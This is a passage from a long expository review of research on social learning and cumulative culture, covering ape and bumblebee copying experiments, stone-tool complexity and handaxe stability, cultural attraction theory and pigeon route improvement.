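To refute the strong form of the hypothesis, researchers would have to show that motivated apes fail to invent a technique and then learn it from demonstrations, and that cues which leave out the technique are not enough. An experiment by Tennie et al. (2010) shows why the second condition matters. Chimpanzees could reach a peanut at the bottom of a tube by spitting in water to float it up. Some saw a demonstrator spit, while others saw water poured in from a bottle. Both groups spat at similar rates, so seeing the action made no apparent difference.

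Apes have also failed to copy techniques that they don't invent. Chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans all failed to learn from demonstrations how to bend material into a loop and use it as a tool. In *Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn how to make and use sharp stone tools*, four chimpanzees learned neither to make nor to use the tools under six social learning conditions. These failures are consistent with the hypothesis, but four animals are too few to show that chimpanzees can't learn these skills.

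### The case for copying

The psychologist Andrew Whiten and others argue that apes do copy techniques. Some of their evidence comes from tasks with two solutions, such as getting food by poking or lifting a stick. When one animal starts using one solution, others in its group tend to adopt it too. Van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate* that if apes reinvented solutions independently, they should use both about equally often.

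However, apes without a demonstrator typically invent both solutions to these tasks, so neither lies outside their zone of latent solutions. A bias towards one solution could also arise without copying if animals are drawn to the part of the apparatus that others touch.

Observations in the wild also suggest copying. Chimpanzee communities differ in the elements they use for termite fishing and in how they combine them. In one group, chimpanzees began putting grass in their ears after another member did it. It seems unlikely that several chimpanzees invented this separately at about the same time, but nobody controlled what they had seen.

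The more recent paper *Chimpanzee culture beyond the conspicuous* reports that wild chimpanzees watch one another at close range to gather information, including about everyday activities such as feeding and grooming. *Variation in cultural attitude, knowledge and individual motivational factors impact engagement* describes field experiments in which communities that already used leaf tools extracted honey with leaves, while those that used sticks extracted it with sticks. These experiments show that chimpanzees' existing habits affect how they solve a new problem, but not how they acquired those habits.

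A commentary on a 2025 paper, *Information-seeking in humans and great apes*, offers an intermediate view. Apes learn what a tool can do by watching where it meets its target, but they mostly work out how to grip it or strike with it by trial and error. On this account, an ape could learn from others that a stone opens a nut without copying how they strike the nut.

### Why nut-cracking remains unsettled

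Chimpanzees in much of Africa live among nuts and suitable stones, but only some communities crack the nuts. In West Africa, the N'Zo-Sassandra river separates those that do from those that don't.

In *Field experiments find no evidence that chimpanzee nut cracking can be independently innovated*, Koops and colleagues (2022) tested a wild community at Seringbara in Guinea that doesn't crack nuts, although some neighbouring communities do. They supplied palm nuts and stones, and in another condition already-cracked nuts. About 20 chimpanzees made roughly 100 visits to two sites over more than a year, and none cracked a nut. Koops and colleagues concluded that chimpanzees cannot readily invent nut-cracking and that it may be a product of cumulative culture.

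Critics replied that the chimpanzees may not have wanted the nuts, since many did not eat the opened ones. The experiment also had no demonstrator, so it couldn't show that these chimpanzees would learn by watching.

Experiments with captive chimpanzees have not settled whether apes copy know-how or reinvent it. *Testing the individual and social learning abilities of task-naïve captive chimpanzees* examined both kinds of learning, but none of its chimpanzees cracked nuts with tools. In an earlier experiment, a chimpanzee named Mawa cracked nuts without a demonstration, but so quickly that the experimenters assumed Mawa had done it before.

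Evidence of a second invention in the wild is also uncertain. In 2006, researchers reported signs of nut-cracking in Cameroon, 1,700 kilometres from the West African communities. Tennie and colleagues treat this as a probable independent invention. However, the researchers found tools and heard sounds but did not see a chimpanzee crack a nut, and people may have left the tools. If neither Mawa nor the Cameroon report counts, nut-cracking does not meet the requirement of two independent chimpanzee inventors.

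Tennie and colleagues also point to the age of the tradition. Archaeologists have found nut-cracking tools about 4,300 years old, which suggest that chimpanzees used the same technique then as now. If chimpanzees had been copying one another, errors should have changed the technique since then. This is weak evidence, because there may be few ways to break a nut with a stone, and a youngster who copies badly can correct the error when the nut stays shut. Copying can also preserve a behavior for a long time, since swamp sparrows copy accurately enough to keep some song syllables for centuries.

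### A skill that no chimpanzee invented

Van Leeuwen and colleagues ran a long baseline test and then a demonstration phase with 66 chimpanzees, who lived in two groups in large forested enclosures at a sanctuary in Zambia. To get peanuts from a box, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer, hold it open against a spring, put the ball in a hole and let the drawer close.

The box stood in each enclosure for three months with about 75 balls nearby, and no chimpanzee used it as intended. The chimpanzees were interested in it, since each group once broke off the lid and ate the stored peanuts. The boxes stayed for another eight months with only occasional checks, and caretakers never found a ball inside.

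The researchers then trained one female in each group, which took eight daily sessions of about 20 minutes, and let the others watch during 39 two-hour sessions. Within two months, 14 of the other 64 chimpanzees had solved the task. Each had watched at least nine successes by others from within 1.5 metres. Some learners solved it more than a thousand times, but one solved it only once. Another chimpanzee watched 406 successes and never solved it.

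Van Leeuwen and colleagues tested whether watching had helped by comparing the order in which chimpanzees solved the task with the record of who had watched whom. Chimpanzees who had watched more successes started handling the box sooner and, once they had started, solved it sooner. The data are compatible with social learning accounting for anywhere from 18.5% to all of the learning events.

The experiment is the best evidence so far that chimpanzees can learn socially what they don't discover alone, but it doesn't settle whether the task was beyond individual invention. If each chimpanzee had a 1% chance of solving it during the baseline, there was about an even chance that none of the 66 would. The extra eight months make such luck less likely. For the demonstration phase, the researchers not only introduced a trained chimpanzee but also moved the box to the mesh of the indoor building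 and had an experimenter hand out the peanuts, which could also have affected the results.

Van Leeuwen and colleagues argue that the chimpanzees learned know-how from the demonstrations, because watching helped even after they had started handling the box. But a chimpanzee who saw a ball go into the drawer might have learned only that balls belong there and then worked out the movements alone. The researchers acknowledge that further studies need to separate these possibilities. A study could show some chimpanzees a ball dropping into an open drawer without any animal moving the ball or the drawer. If they learned as well as those who watched a skilled chimpanzee, they would not have needed to copy the actions.

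### Bumblebees and the two-step box

*Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* (Bridges, Royka and colleagues, 2024), published the same day as that study, reported a similar result in an animal with a much smaller brain. A bee had to push a blue tab aside before it could push a red tab to reach sugar solution. The first step brought no reward, which made it very hard to discover. The researchers could train demonstrators only by temporarily putting a reward under the blue tab.

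Three colonies without demonstrators had access to closed boxes for three hours a day, two for 12 days and one for 24, and no bee opened a box. The researchers then paired 15 naive bees with trained demonstrators for up to 40 sessions. Five passed a test alone, although they had never received a reward for pushing the blue tab.

The baseline is more convincing than in the ape experiments because bumblebees live short lives. In one earlier study, foragers worked for about eight days on average and 22 at most. But Bridges and colleagues concede that one bee in a million might solve the box without help.

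The learners probably did not imitate. Some demonstrators opened the box by pushing one tab, walking or flying around, and then pushing the other, while the rest squeezed between the tabs in a single movement. Five of the ten observers with squeezing demonstrators learned, compared with none of the five whose demonstrators pushed the tabs separately. If the method made no difference, there would still be about an 8% chance that all five learners had squeezing demonstrators, so the contrast is suggestive but not conclusive. Bridges and colleagues think observers who followed closely behind a squeezing bee ended up squeezing through themselves, and so linked the movement to the reward.

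Learning something that no individual could invent is therefore not a reliable sign of imitation in either chimpanzees or bees. It also doesn't make a culture cumulative, because human trainers supplied the bees' skill complete and no bee had to improve it.

### Children, monkeys and connected chimpanzees

In 2012, Lewis Dean and colleagues gave children, chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys a puzzle box with three stages, each giving a better reward than the last. In five of eight groups of three- and four-year-old children, at least two children reached the final stage within two and a half hours. Only one of 33 chimpanzees reached it in 30 hours, and no capuchin reached it in 53 hours. Children did better when they imitated others and when others instructed them or shared rewards with them. The researchers did not see this combination of behaviour in the chimpanzees or capuchins.

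The gap in performance is large, but the experiment cannot show how much of it came from accurate copying, because the children also talked, cooperated, and already had years of experience with human-made objects. One chimpanzee reached the final stage, so the problem for the others may have been that the solution didn't spread, not that they couldn't perform it.

Gunasekaram and colleagues (2024), in *Population connectivity shapes the distribution and complexity of chimpanzee cumulative culture*, compared genetic signs of migration with foraging behaviour among wild chimpanzees at 35 sites across Africa. Populations that shared complex tool sets tended to have genetic links, which suggests that migrants spread the techniques. With one such set, chimpanzees dig down to an underground termite nest with a stout stick, then fish for termites with a stem whose tip they have frayed into a brush.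 Gunasekaram and colleagues conclude that chimpanzees have a few cases of cumulative culture, and that limited contact between groups has kept them rare.

Dean and colleagues report a related proposal from 2012 that greater sociability might be enough to produce cumulative culture. In the simplest threshold model, this would mean that apes lack demonstrators rather than fidelity. But the genetic evidence doesn't show what migrants passed on. A newcomer who fishes for termites gives others cues as well as a demonstration. Populations linked by migration also share genes, which could make their members more likely to invent the same things.

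### Is human culture distinctive because it is open-ended?

Some animal traditions change cumulatively. After conservationists moved bighorn sheep to places where earlier populations had died out, the sheep did not migrate at first. According to *The growing methodological toolkit for identifying and studying social learning and culture*, a 2025 review, their migrations lengthened over decades and generations, and they became better at reaching fresh grazing higher up. In 1953, a young female Japanese macaque began rinsing sand off sweet potatoes in a stream. Within a decade, macaques were dipping potatoes in seawater between bites, possibly for the taste, and some later dug secluded pools where others could not steal the food.

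Morgan and Feldman (2024), in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, conclude that neither cumulative change nor high-fidelity transmission is unique to human culture. They compare human culture with animal cultures and with other forms of inheritance, including parental effects, in which a parent's condition or behaviour affects its offspring by means other than inherited genes. Like Borg and colleagues, they argue that human culture stands out because it has no fixed limit. ASU News' *What makes human culture unique?* (2024) gives humpback whale songs as an example of animal culture that evolves, spreads between groups and becomes more complex. A whale tradition that can only produce new songs is still limited, however, because it will never lead to a tool.

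Morgan and Feldman suggest that humans can go further because they can plan long sequences of actions with smaller goals nested inside larger ones. Making a spear, for example, includes the separate goal of making glue. If this is right, a learner who cannot keep a long sequence in mind will struggle both to invent it and to copy it. The same mental change could therefore improve both, so open-endedness may not be an alternative to fidelity.

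### Where this leaves a fidelity threshold

If the strong form of the latent-solutions hypothesis is right, apes have zero fidelity for any technique they cannot invent alone, which puts them far below the threshold. More demonstrators can make up for low fidelity but not for zero fidelity. The ancestors of humans would then have needed some ability to copy know-how before greater sociability could make a difference.

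The Zambian experiment is hard to reconcile with a fidelity of zero if the chimpanzees copied know-how. The number of skilled animals rose from two, both trained, to 16 in two months, so the skill spread easily. Conditions favoured learning, with peanuts as a reward and demonstrations at a fixed place, and a young chimpanzee in the wild might see far fewer successes. But if chimpanzees can also copy with such fidelity in the wild, something other than fidelity must keep their culture simple.

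One candidate explanation is that improving on what others do is difficult. *The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution* describes a tournament between learning strategies. Strategies that refined existing behaviour generally did poorly unless the behaviour around them was already refined. Morgan and Feldman propose another explanation, that the range of possible inventions is limited. A species that copied accurately but had few possible traits would acquire them all and then stop accumulating more, like Lewis and Laland's simulated populations that ran out of seed traits.

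A species may also not have a single threshold to cross, because fidelity can depend on the technique as well as the learner, as the bumblebee results suggest. Apes could then be above the threshold for techniques whose workings are easy to see and below it for those that depend on a particular grip or blow. Humans would differ from apes in how many techniques they can sustain, and that number could have grown gradually even if each technique has a sharp threshold.

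## What do stone tools show about when accumulation began?

Stone tools became much more complex during the last million years, but archaeologists know of too few early sites to tell how sudden the change was. Before and during that change, toolmakers on three continents made the same basic kind of handaxe for over a million years. Some researchers attribute this stability to very accurate copying, while others think the toolmakers hardly copied each other.

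### The Oldowan and the Acheulean

The Oldowan is the earliest widespread stone technology. A toolmaker held a stone, called a core, and struck it near the edge with another stone to knock off sharp flakes. In *The Evolution of Stone Tool Traditions*, Paige (2022) dates the Oldowan to about 2.8 to 1.8 million years ago. Some tools from Lomekwi in Kenya are about 3.3 million years old. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* (2026) estimates from the dates of known sites that the Oldowan began 3.15 to 3.44 million years ago. If so, the Lomekwi tools may belong to it.

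Handaxes are the defining tool of the Acheulean, the technology that followed. *The acheulean handaxe* (Corbey, Jagich and colleagues, 2016) dates the oldest to about 1.76 million years ago and the youngest to between 300,000 and 200,000 years ago. To make one, a toolmaker strikes flakes from one face of a block or large flake, then turns it over and strikes the scars to remove flakes from the other face. The two faces meet in a long cutting edge. Later toolmakers often prepared the edge before striking it. By about 500,000 years ago, some handaxes had the thin, symmetrical teardrop shape that Emory University (2021) describes as a sign of much greater sophistication.

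Handaxes kept the same basic plan of two worked faces arranged around one long axis, but their shapes range from pointed to nearly round. Examples from Boxgrove in England are 12 to 14.5 centimetres long, while one from Isampur in India measures 22.5 centimetres. Over time, handaxes generally became smaller, thinner and more standardised. Some differences may reflect the available stone or repeated resharpening, and one archaeologist argues that the category groups objects that are only superficially similar. Similarly, Paige argues that archaeologists have never systematically defined the boundaries of the Oldowan and the Acheulean, so the labels can hide a good deal of change.

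### Counting the steps

Archaeologists can avoid relying on such labels by counting the different steps needed to make a tool. *Measuring the complexity of lithic technology* (2013) proposed this count, modelled on Oswalt's count of the working parts of hunter-gatherers' tools. Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, applied it across the whole archaeological record. ScienceAlert reports that they compared 62 toolmaking sequences from 57 sites.

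Paige and Perreault (2023) explain the method in detail in *A Dataset Describing the Manufacturing of Stone Tools Over 3 Million Years*. It covers 33 possible toolmaking steps, including striking with a hard hammer, rotating the core, heating the stone so that it flakes better, and pressing flakes off instead of striking them. The researchers read published descriptions of each site's tools and used a written codebook to decide whether each step was present.

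They then estimated how many steps toolmakers could manage without cumulative culture, using three kinds of evidence:

- **Apes.** Chimpanzees at Taï crack nuts with a hammer and an anvil, which counts as two steps. Those in the Goualougo Triangle in Congo make termite-fishing probes with brush tips, which takes up to six, including one to restore the brush.
- **Random flaking.** In an experiment by Moore and Perston, the toolmaker chose at random among suitable places to strike and had no plan except to remove large flakes. This still produced some handaxes and cores that looked deliberately prepared. The longest sequence had five steps.
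- **Inexperienced people.** The researchers also counted the techniques that beginners invented in an experiment by Snyder and colleagues, who concluded that early flaking techniques do not require cultural transmission.

The last result is compatible with the experiments in which teaching helped beginners flake stone, since people can benefit from help with a technique they could also discover alone.

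The table combines the period ranges from ScienceAlert and Arizona State University's *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024):

| Technology | Steps |
|---|---|
| Range achievable without cumulative culture | 1–6 |
| Stone tools, 3.3 to 1.8 million years ago | 2–4 |
| Stone tools, 1.8 million to 600,000 years ago | 4–7 |
| Stone tools, after 600,000 years ago | 5–18 |

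Paige and Perreault conclude that hominins (humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees) relied on cumulative culture by at least 600,000 years ago. The tools clearly exceed what toolmakers could achieve without it, and quickly become more complex, only after that date. According to Arizona State University, hearths and wooden structures appear in the same broad period, the Middle Pleistocene (about 770,000 to 130,000 years ago).

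Paige's earlier thesis used the same method on 56 sequences but dated the first tools that exceeded the ape and random-flaking baselines to about 1.8 million years ago. One sequence of that age, from Nyabusosi, had seven steps, while the chimpanzees' termite probe had six. The 2024 paper treats such tools as only slightly above the baseline, so the proposed dates differ by more than a million years largely because of how much weight is given to one extra step.

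### What the count can miss

The baselines may be too high. The six-step termite probe comes from one of the complex chimpanzee tool sets that Gunasekaram and colleagues regard as cumulative culture. Modern beginners also have larger brains than early hominins and have grown up using tools, so they may invent techniques that *Homo erectus* could not. If either baseline is too high, cumulative culture could have begun well before 600,000 years ago.

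The number of steps is also a poor measure of how hard they are. Each step counts once, no matter how often a toolmaker repeats it or how much skill it takes. Paige's thesis counts nine steps for the handaxes from Boxgrove, but modern people probably need more than a hundred hours of practice, as well as spoken teaching, to master making them.

*Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* proposes instead measuring how the parts of a task depend on one another. For example, preparing the edge before striking is a small task nested within the task of removing a flake. By this measure, removing a flake involves four nested levels in the Oldowan and six in the late Acheulean. The increase happened within the Acheulean, which was supposedly static.

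Accumulated improvements also need not make tools more complex, since a better method might need fewer steps. *Complexity and technological evolution* points out that finding new artefacts descended from older ones does not show that complexity has grown.

The archaeological record poses other problems. Archaeologists tend to describe a site's most sophisticated tools, and small collections may lack evidence of rare toolmaking steps. One layer can contain tools from several generations, making it look as if a single group knew every technique. Wooden tools usually rot, so nobody can tell whether early hominins in Africa made complex ones.

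Old sites are also scarce. Only 12 of the 56 sequences in Paige's thesis are more than 770,000 years old, although they cover about three-quarters of the period. A larger sample of recent tools is more likely to include an exceptionally complex one, but that alone would not raise the median number of steps, which doubled from 5 in the early sequences to 10 in those from 770,000 to 12,000 years ago. The increase in complexity is therefore probably real, even if its date is uncertain.

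### Why did handaxes change so little?

Handaxes didn't become much more complex for a very long time, and they didn't diverge much between regions. Many explanations account for only one of these facts.

Poor copying can explain why stone tools did not progress past the glass ceiling that *Paleolithic Punctuations and Equilibria* describes, but it should also make separate traditions diverge. Explaining the lack of progress by small populations raises the same difficulty. Small populations lose hard skills more easily, but Richerson and Boyd argue that traditions in small, isolated groups should also diverge quickly, and Corbey and colleagues adopt their argument.

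Accurate copying can explain the resemblance. Shipton, Petraglia and Paddayya, for example, attribute the uniformity of handaxes to "a propensity for true imitation". But toolmakers who copied accurately could also have passed on improvements, so this explanation needs a reason why improvements were rare. Paige suggests that early hominins had short childhoods in which to learn and hands less suited to work that was both forceful and delicate.

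Researchers have thus used both high and low fidelity to explain the same tools. They can't tell from the stability of handaxes how accurately the makers copied unless they also know something about innovation, function or individual learning.

### How quickly should handaxes have drifted?

In *An Experimental Test of the Accumulated Copying Error Model of Cultural Mutation*, Kempe, Lycett and Mesoudi (2012) tested how far tool size would drift if toolmakers simply copied one another as accurately as they could. If unnoticed copying errors are random, the average size across separate traditions should stay the same, but the traditions should become increasingly different from one another.

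The experiment had 200 participants in 20 chains of ten. Each saw the previous person's handaxe image on an iPad and resized another image to match it. The copying errors had a standard deviation of 3.43%, and the chains diverged about as fast as the model predicted. However, the average size rose in chains where participants began with an image that was too large, perhaps because they stopped shrinking it too soon.

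If all chains start at the same size and the standard deviation of copying error is σ, the variation between them after t copies, as a share of the average size, is

√((1 + σ²)ᵗ − 1).

With a copying error of 3.43% (σ = 0.0343), variation reaches 30% after about 73 copies. Kempe and colleagues found the same variation in length among 2,601 real handaxes from 21 sites dating to between 1.5 million and 300,000 years ago. When they simulated a sample that mixed handaxes from many generations, as the archaeological sample does, variation still passed 30% in fewer than 200 generations, or 4,000 years. To keep variation at 30% over 1.2 million years, the copying error would have to be about 0.17%, a twentieth of what they measured.

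Accurate copying alone therefore can't explain why handaxe size varied so little, because toolmakers would have had to copy size more precisely than they could see. Copying could still explain why they kept working both faces, since a learner can copy that feature without measuring anything.

Corbey and colleagues see the mismatch as evidence that genes partly controlled the form of handaxes. They argue that copying errors would have accumulated no matter how closely a handaxe's form was tied to its function. But toolmakers could have counteracted those errors without noticing each one. If each maker corrected 1% of the difference between the handaxe they copied and a size that suited their hand, variation would level off at about 25%. That is close to the 30% that Kempe and colleagues found for length and the 23% they found for breadth.

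A functional optimum is therefore enough to explain the limited variation in handaxe size. Kempe and colleagues suggest that toolmakers might have rejected handaxes that did not fit the hand, or learned what size worked by using them. Neither process requires accurate copying of size or genes that specify it.

### Genes, reinvention and skill

The genetic hypothesis deserves attention for other reasons. Corbey and colleagues note that archaeologists have usually assumed that toolmakers learned from one another, without comparing this explanation with the alternatives. They also describe complex bird behaviours with a substantial genetic component. A genetic predisposition could explain why handaxes were so widespread and changed so slowly. But the evidence is largely indirect, and a fixed sequence of inherited movements would not work because every stone is different.

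Individual reinvention would also explain both facts if young hominins worked out toolmaking for themselves near adults, as the latent-solutions hypothesis proposes for apes. Random flaking makes this plausible for simple tools and perhaps for early handaxes. Reinvention is much less plausible for the finest late handaxes, which modern people take a long time to learn to make.

The best explanation may be that several of these processes operated together and their relative importance changed over time. The need for usable tools could have kept handaxes within a practical range of sizes throughout the Acheulean, while social learning could have become more important as toolmaking became more difficult.

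Sterelny (2023), in *Niche Construction, Cumulative Culture, and the Social Transmission of Expertise*, describes how accumulation could begin gradually. Sterelny argues that making a handaxe is a skill that toolmakers acquire by combining practice with many kinds of help, not by copying a fixed recipe. The amount people know can also grow before any one technique becomes complex. An observant person could discover any single fact that foragers know about plants, but not everything they know about hundreds or thousands of species. More knowledge creates more opportunities for invention. For example, cord first made for snares could later be used for nets, bows and clothing.

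This account does not require a sudden improvement in copying, although Sterelny expects feedback to strengthen once skills pass a certain level. But knowledge of plants and animals leaves far less evidence than stone tools do.

### A jump, a slope or several steps?

Key, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, found no gap in time between African Oldowan sites long enough to suggest that hominins had lost the ability to make stone tools. This is consistent with an unbroken tradition, but hominins who lost flaking and quickly reinvented it would also leave no visible gap.

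At Jaljulia in Israel, late Acheulean toolmakers worked cores in several ways. They also struck large flakes from some handaxes in a way that resembles striking flakes from a specially prepared core. *Late Acheulian stone-working by the riverbank* (2025) treats these handaxes as evidence of cumulative culture before the end of the Lower Palaeolithic, the earliest part of the Stone Age.

Colagè and d'Errico (2025), in *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission*, propose that cultural transmission evolved in several steps. They considered what kind of learning was needed to pass on each of 103 cultural traits. They conclude that hominins could explain things to one another by at least 600,000 years ago, perhaps with both gestures and words, and that the period from 200,000 to 100,000 years ago was crucial for modern language. As Colagè and d'Errico acknowledge,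 these dates depend partly on modern archaeologists' judgements about which skills are difficult to learn.

In a thesis, Paige looked for a single date when complexity began to rise faster. Using the original data, Paige estimated a 90% probability that it fell between 740,000 and 40,000 years ago. After allowing for measurement errors and the shortage of old sites, the range widened to almost the entire record, from 3.39 million years ago to the present, though the last million years remained the most likely period. Because the analysis assumed exactly one change in pace, it could not show whether the change was sudden, gradual or in several steps.

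A jump limited to modern humans looks unlikely. In the thesis, six Neanderthal or closely related sequences had 9 to 13 steps, while 11 modern human sequences older than 12,000 years had 7 to 15, with similar medians. These samples are small, but they suggest the two species inherited much of their ability from a common ancestor.

The evidence best fits a gradual increase that sped up during the last million years, possibly with several steps along the way. The stone tools show no sign of the runaway growth that some threshold models produce. In the earlier example of a repertoire just beyond the threshold, the number of traits doubled about every 9,500 years. By contrast, Paige's count of the kinds of tool and core at each site reached 8 by about 1.25 million years ago and 17 by about 200,000 years ago. The count has only 21 categories, so it could not record runaway growth for long, but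 growth at that rate would have filled them all within about 15,000 years.

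## Can culture be stable and improve without accurate copying?

Culture can be stable without accurate copying if learners tend to change a trait towards the same form. Handaxes, for example, would have stayed a similar size if makers corrected each copy slightly towards a size that suited the hand. Improvement is harder to explain this way, because such changes lead only to forms that learners already favour.

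The central idea of cultural attraction theory is that culture can be stable without accurate copying. The anthropologist Dan Sperber proposed the theory, and Nicolas Claidière, Olivier Morin, Thom Scott-Phillips and others developed it. According to the theory, learners rarely reproduce a trait exactly. They see or hear only part of what a demonstrator knows and reconstruct the rest from their own memories, skills and expectations. A form that their reconstructions tend to converge on is called a cultural attractor.

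Suppose children copy a drawing of a cat's face in a chain. Each child sees the previous drawing for two seconds and then draws it from memory. In the first drawing, one eye is 16 millimetres too low. The next child remembers a cat rather than the mistake, so draws the eye only 8 millimetres too low, and the child after that draws it 4 millimetres too low. If each child halves the error but also makes a random slip of about 1 millimetre, the eye eventually stays within roughly 1.2 millimetres of its usual place. If the children traced each drawing instead, with the same random slip but no correction, they would copy the first drawing far more accurately. But after a hundred tracings the eye would typically be 10 millimetres from where it started, and it would keep drifting.

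Borrowed words change in a similar way. When Hawaiian speakers adopt English words, they turn *b* and *f* into *p*, and *t*, *d*, *s* and *g* into *k*. Acerbi, Charbonneau and colleagues (2021) describe this in *Culture without copying or selection* and call it convergent transformation. People change the versions as they reproduce them, whereas in selection they copy some versions more often than others. In *Reasons to be fussy about cultural evolution*, Morin goes further and argues that a general capacity for faithful imitation is neither necessary nor sufficient for traditions.

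### Stability without copying or selection

Acerbi and colleagues tested the argument with a simulation in which each cultural item is a point on a square. Its two coordinates could stand for the length and width of an arrowhead. At every step, a new population of 100 items replaces the old one, and the researchers compared two ways of producing the new items:

- **Biased sampling.** Each new item starts from whichever of two randomly chosen items is closer to the centre of the square, then moves a short distance in a random direction. This represents fairly accurate copying combined with selection.
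- **Convergent transformation.** Each new item starts from one randomly chosen item. It moves anywhere from zero to twice that item's distance from the centre, usually in roughly the centre's direction. Under these rules, about 65% of new items land closer to the centre than the item they came from.

Both processes produced a stable population. Accurate copying without selection did not, because small random errors added up and the average item drifted.

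The two processes looked different while the population was far from the centre. Under biased sampling, the typical difference between an item and its source stayed the same. Under convergent transformation, it was large at first and then fell quickly, because items move less as they approach the centre. Acerbi notes in *A continuum of fidelity and selection* that an observer could mistake the small differences in the later stage for skill at copying. Larger populations also settled faster, but only under biased sampling.

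The simulation's rules produce part of the stability, because an item exactly at the centre can never change. The simulation also has only one attractor, so every society would end up with the same culture. A single attractor can help explain why many societies make masks, since faces readily catch people's attention, but not why one village's masks have a particular pattern. Acerbi and colleagues reply that many factors affect how people transform real traits, and that these factors vary between cases and over time.

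They also combined convergent transformation with copying that involved no selection. More accurate copying made convergent transformation more common rather than holding items where they were, because items that came near the centre were more likely to stay there.

### When reconstruction behaves like inheritance

Now suppose the party drawings have two attractors, so that an ambiguous face turns into either a cat or a rabbit. Henrich and Boyd (2002), in *On Modeling Cognition and Culture*, showed that strong attractors like these can make culture behave more like genetic inheritance. They were answering Sperber and others, who had argued that reconstruction overwhelms the effects of people's choices about whom to copy.

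In one of their examples, beliefs about the Moon range from thinking it is a conscious being with goals to thinking it is a lifeless rock. Mixed beliefs are possible, such as that physical laws move the Moon but its colour shows its mood. These are harder to think about, so learners infer something closer to one of the extremes.

In a simulation of 200 people, each learner adopted a belief halfway between the demonstrator's and the nearer of two attractors, one at each extreme. People at one attractor were 5% more likely to serve as demonstrators than people at the other. Intermediate beliefs soon disappeared, and learners then reproduced either extreme almost perfectly. After that, the 5% advantage determined which belief spread. With this advantage, a belief held by 40% of people takes about 53 rounds of learning to reach 90%.

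The two models are compatible. Attractors determine which forms are available, and if there is more than one, selection can determine which one spreads. If selection favours a form that is not an attractor, the outcome depends on whether selection or attraction is stronger.

Henrich and Boyd also showed that conformity can correct errors. If learners misjudge each demonstrator's belief 20% of the time, but observe ten demonstrators and adopt the belief that seems most common, only about 2% of them fail to adopt a belief that all ten share.

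Conformity is less effective at maintaining a belief when copying errors favour another. Suppose learners observe twenty people, with an error rate of 30%, and break ties at random. Conformity can maintain a belief in about 95% of the population if learners mistake each belief for the other equally often, but if they only mistake the first belief for the second, the first disappears within about a dozen rounds. Real errors can be lopsided. In *Unknotting the interactive effects of learning processes on cultural evolutionary dynamics*, for example, errors turn reef knots into granny knots. *Norm reinforcement, not conformity or environmental factors* models traditions that a shared bias would erode, and concludes that norm reinforcement sustains cultural differences better than conformity does.

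In Henrich and Boyd's third model, an early version of Henrich's treadmill, culture can improve without accurate individual copying if the population is large enough and learners are good at choosing demonstrators.

### Which parts of a trait need copying?

Most researchers now accept that people both preserve and reconstruct what they learn, according to *What are cultural attractors?* They disagree about how much each process matters. Acerbi suggests mapping kinds of culture by fidelity and selection. Traits that people copy accurately and selectively would be in one corner, and those that depend mainly on reconstruction in the opposite one. Skills that are very hard to acquire might combine low fidelity with strong selection. The map is a sketch, and nobody has measured where particular traditions belong on it.

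Another possibility is that people copy some parts of a trait and reconstruct others. *Replication and emergence in cultural transmission* proposes that learners copy actions faithfully and develop knowledge, skills and values as they use those actions. A girl who copies the folds of her brother's paper plane may learn what each fold is for only by throwing her own. Her understanding will resemble his because she performs similar actions in a similar environment, not because she copied his thoughts.

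What people pass on also depends on how much their environment changes. *Environmental variability shapes the representational format of cultural learning* (Roberts-Gaal, Bolic and Cushman, 2025) reports an experiment in which participants left information for later generations. They more often passed on procedures when conditions were stable, and goals and causes when conditions varied. Procedures are easy to learn but may stop working when conditions change, while someone who knows the goal can find another way to reach it.

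Trial and error can also repair a poor copy. If a recipe has 20 steps and a learner copies each correctly 90% of the time, the whole recipe comes out right only 12% of the time. If the learner can tell when a step has gone wrong and gets up to three more attempts at it, each with a 50% chance of success, the figure rises to 78%, although the initial copying is no better.

Whether culture can be stable and improve without accurate copying depends on feedback. A learner who finds out only at the end that a recipe has failed does not know which step to change, and with a poison or a medicine the failure may be invisible or fatal. Acerbi and Mesoudi therefore think that technologies whose workings are hard to see need faithful copying. People may be able to copy more faithfully when they need to. Preschool children, for example, imitate more closely when an adult presents an action as a convention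 rather than as a means to an end.

### How far can pigeons improve a route?

Reconstruction can improve a tradition if learners are already biased towards a better solution, as homing pigeons appear to be. In *Cumulative culture can emerge from collective intelligence in animal groups*, Sasaki and Biro (2017) repeatedly replaced experienced birds with newcomers. The birds' routes home across 8.6 kilometres became 1.2 kilometres shorter between the first generation and the fifth. Single birds and unchanging pairs made the same number of flights, 60, but their routes settled early and then changed by no more than about 50 metres.

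Sasaki and Biro proposed that newcomers introduce changes and that pairs keep the ones that work. But *Cumulative route improvements spontaneously emerge in artificial navigators* reproduces the pattern with simulated birds that do not judge routes. They head roughly towards home, stay close to each other, remember landmarks and avoid sharp turns. An experienced bird follows a remembered detour, while a newcomer has no remembered route, so it is more likely to stray towards home. The newcomer pulls the pair slightly in that direction and memorises the shorter route. Improvement between generations almost vanished when the simulated birds lost their memory, their tendency to stay together or, after the first generation, their sense of direction.

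Banerjee, Francisco and Kao (2026), in *Cognitive simplicity drives collective route improvements in homing pigeons*, compared the real flights with seven ways in which two birds might merge their routes. All seven produced improvement, but simple averaging fitted the flights best. New and experienced birds had equal influence, and the researchers found no direct evidence that birds imitated earlier routes or judged which route was shorter. Averaging should also have helped the unchanging pairs, but they flew little better than single birds. However, only six such pairs provided usable data.

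Averaging can improve routes only to a limited extent. The newest bird's own route makes up half of the pair's route, the previous bird's makes up a quarter, and earlier birds contribute less and less. If all birds make independent errors of the same typical size, even an endless chain reduces error only as much as averaging three birds' routes equally. The simulated birds' improvement is also limited because no route can be shorter than a straight line. Banerjee and colleagues add that complex human inventions are unlikely to arise from averaging existing behaviour.

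Improvements that learners would not favour on their own are harder to accumulate. Learners can reconstruct the parts of a tradition they would supply anyway, but accumulating anything else requires either good retention or effective selection of the best versions.

### Did communities inherit culture before individuals could copy it?

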